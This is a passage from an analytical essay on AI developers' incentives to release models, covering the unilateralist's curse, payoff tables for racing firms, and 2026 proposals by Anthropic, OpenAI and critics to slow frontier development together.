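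Someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the policy change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they expected people to be upset. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise to pause alone. A critic can fairly reply that if the promise always depended on competitors, Anthropic should have stated that condition alongside the promise.

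The dispute is over what a pause by one company alone would achieve. A consequentialist shouldn't want a pause that would only put a less careful company in the lead, but a pause might be worth a great deal if it would change what governments, customers and other companies regard as normal. In its policy, Anthropic asserts that pausing alone would put less careful companies in the lead, but it doesn't estimate the effect on those norms.

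### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the public good can release too much. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. If any scientist can publish alone, the one most optimistic about publishing effectively decides for the whole group.

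Suppose a release would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in developers' estimates. If those errors are normally distributed, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the harm is twice as large, the figure for five developers falls to 11%, so the unilateralist's curse mainly affects close decisions.

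A developer who favours a release should therefore consider who else could have made it but didn't. Suppose the release was initially equally likely to be good or bad by one standard deviation, and four other developers have considered it and declined. The odds that it is harmful are then about 149 to 1. This calculation assumes that the others declined because they thought the release harmful. If they just hadn't finished building the system, the fact that they haven't released it is not evidence of harm.

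Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested several remedies, including sharing evidence, setting a higher threshold for one's own estimate before acting, and deferring to the group. Each remedy blocks some good releases as well as bad ones. The table compares four rules applied to five developers, for a release that is harmful or beneficial by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release goes ahead |
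|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each requires an estimate at least 0.83 standard deviations above zero | 16% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote among developers works well against independent errors but not shared ones. Developers read the same research and all profit from releasing. If this raised everyone's estimate by one standard deviation, each would approve the harmful release half the time, and so would the majority. Voting also takes time, requires rivals to share secrets, and may break competition law. Each developer could instead require a higher estimate of the benefit before releasing, which needs no meetings, but the developers who ignore this standard will be the ones who release.

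The unilateralist's curse is worst for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. It also explains part of the argument that someone else will release the system anyway. A developer who correctly judges the release harmful still faces a 50% chance that at least one of the other four will misjudge it. This gives the developer a reason to show the others the evidence before considering a release of its own.

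### Why two developers may both release

Developers can also agree that waiting would be better and still release. Suppose companies A and B each have a system that needs more safety work. Each release costs outsiders $40 million, which the companies don't pay. The table gives A's profit, then B's, then the outsiders' loss, all in millions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50; outsiders lose 0 | 0, 70; outsiders lose 40 |
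| **A releases** | 70, 0; outsiders lose 40 | 30, 30; outsiders lose 80 |

If B waits, A earns $70 million by releasing and $50 million by waiting. If B releases, A earns $30 million by releasing and nothing by waiting. A therefore releases regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Including the effect on outsiders, the result is a total loss of $20 million, whereas both waiting would have produced a gain of $100 million. In economic models of AI adoption, firms that ignore social damage also tend to move too early.

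Making the companies pay for the harm would change this. If each release cost its developer the full $40 million, both would wait. If the law made them pay only $25 million, the profits would be:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 0, 45 |
| **A releases** | 45, 0 | 5, 5 |

Neither company now wants to release if the other waits. But if A thinks B is more than 50% likely to release, A earns more by releasing too. Both could end up with 5 instead of 50, purely because each feared losing the race.

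A consequentialist running company A would count the effects on outsiders and B's profits as well as her own company's profits. In the original table, she would wait even if she were certain that B would release, since the total would be 30 if she waited and −20 if she also released. The harm to her company from losing the race isn't enough to justify releasing. She needs a reason to think that her release would make B's system less harmful. If B alone would cost outsiders $110 million, and competition from her safer product would hold the total loss to $80 million, she should release.

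In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. His evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't estimate which effect is larger, though Anthropic's case for taking part depends on the answer.

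### Proposals to slow down together

In autumn 2026 the leading companies began to call for coordination. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing improvements in AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His November essay outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors, and a requirement that safety keep pace with capabilities. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that authorities could block a model's training or use under some conditions.

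A power to block releases would change the payoffs directly if companies expected the authorities to use it. In the first table, a penalty of more than $30 million per release makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authorities catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed $60 million. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. This would make them take more of the damage to outsiders into account. However, families can struggle to prove what caused a death, and no company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

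The limit on AI building AI would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. If the rule applied to everyone, a company could wait with much less fear of falling behind. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait alone, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps show some willingness to accept a disadvantage, but they don't change its competitors' incentives. The disadvantage may also be smaller than it looks. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence.

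OpenAI proposed shared limits at about the same time, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. If nobody can detect a violation, the expected penalty is close to zero and companies keep racing.

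Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it wouldn't prevent accidents during development, like the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would also still race to build the strongest private model.

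Some critics think the companies mainly want to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush smaller competitors, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The first payoff table supports this suspicion. Each company earns 50 if both wait and 30 if both release, and these profits would be the same even if the product harmed nobody. The companies' enthusiasm for an agreement is therefore poor evidence that it would benefit the public. If they agreed to delay a useful product such as the health adviser for a year, 600 people could die as a result.

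Someone outside the industry therefore needs to decide what the agreement covers, and the evaluators need to be independent of the developers they evaluate. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and a firm with that much to lose might hesitate to report its client.

Other critics want more than a slower pace. Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban with a large enough penalty would change developers' incentives more than a waiting period would, but it would also give up any benefits such systems could safely bring.

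American law wouldn't change the incentives of developers in China. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which he hopes will preserve an American lead. If the nearest Chinese developer were nine months behind, American companies could wait three months and stay ahead. But the export controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

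Without a binding law, a company can still promise to wait for as long as its rivals do. Suppose A in the first table makes this promise and releases as soon as it discovers that B has. If B's release goes unnoticed for a fraction *f* of the period, B earns 70*f* + 30(1 − *f*). When *f* is below one-half, this is less than the 50 B would earn by waiting. The evaluators' access matters most here, because an evaluator inside the company could notice a release within days, while a competitor might need months. The promise works only if A can respond in time and B believes that A would keep waiting if B did.
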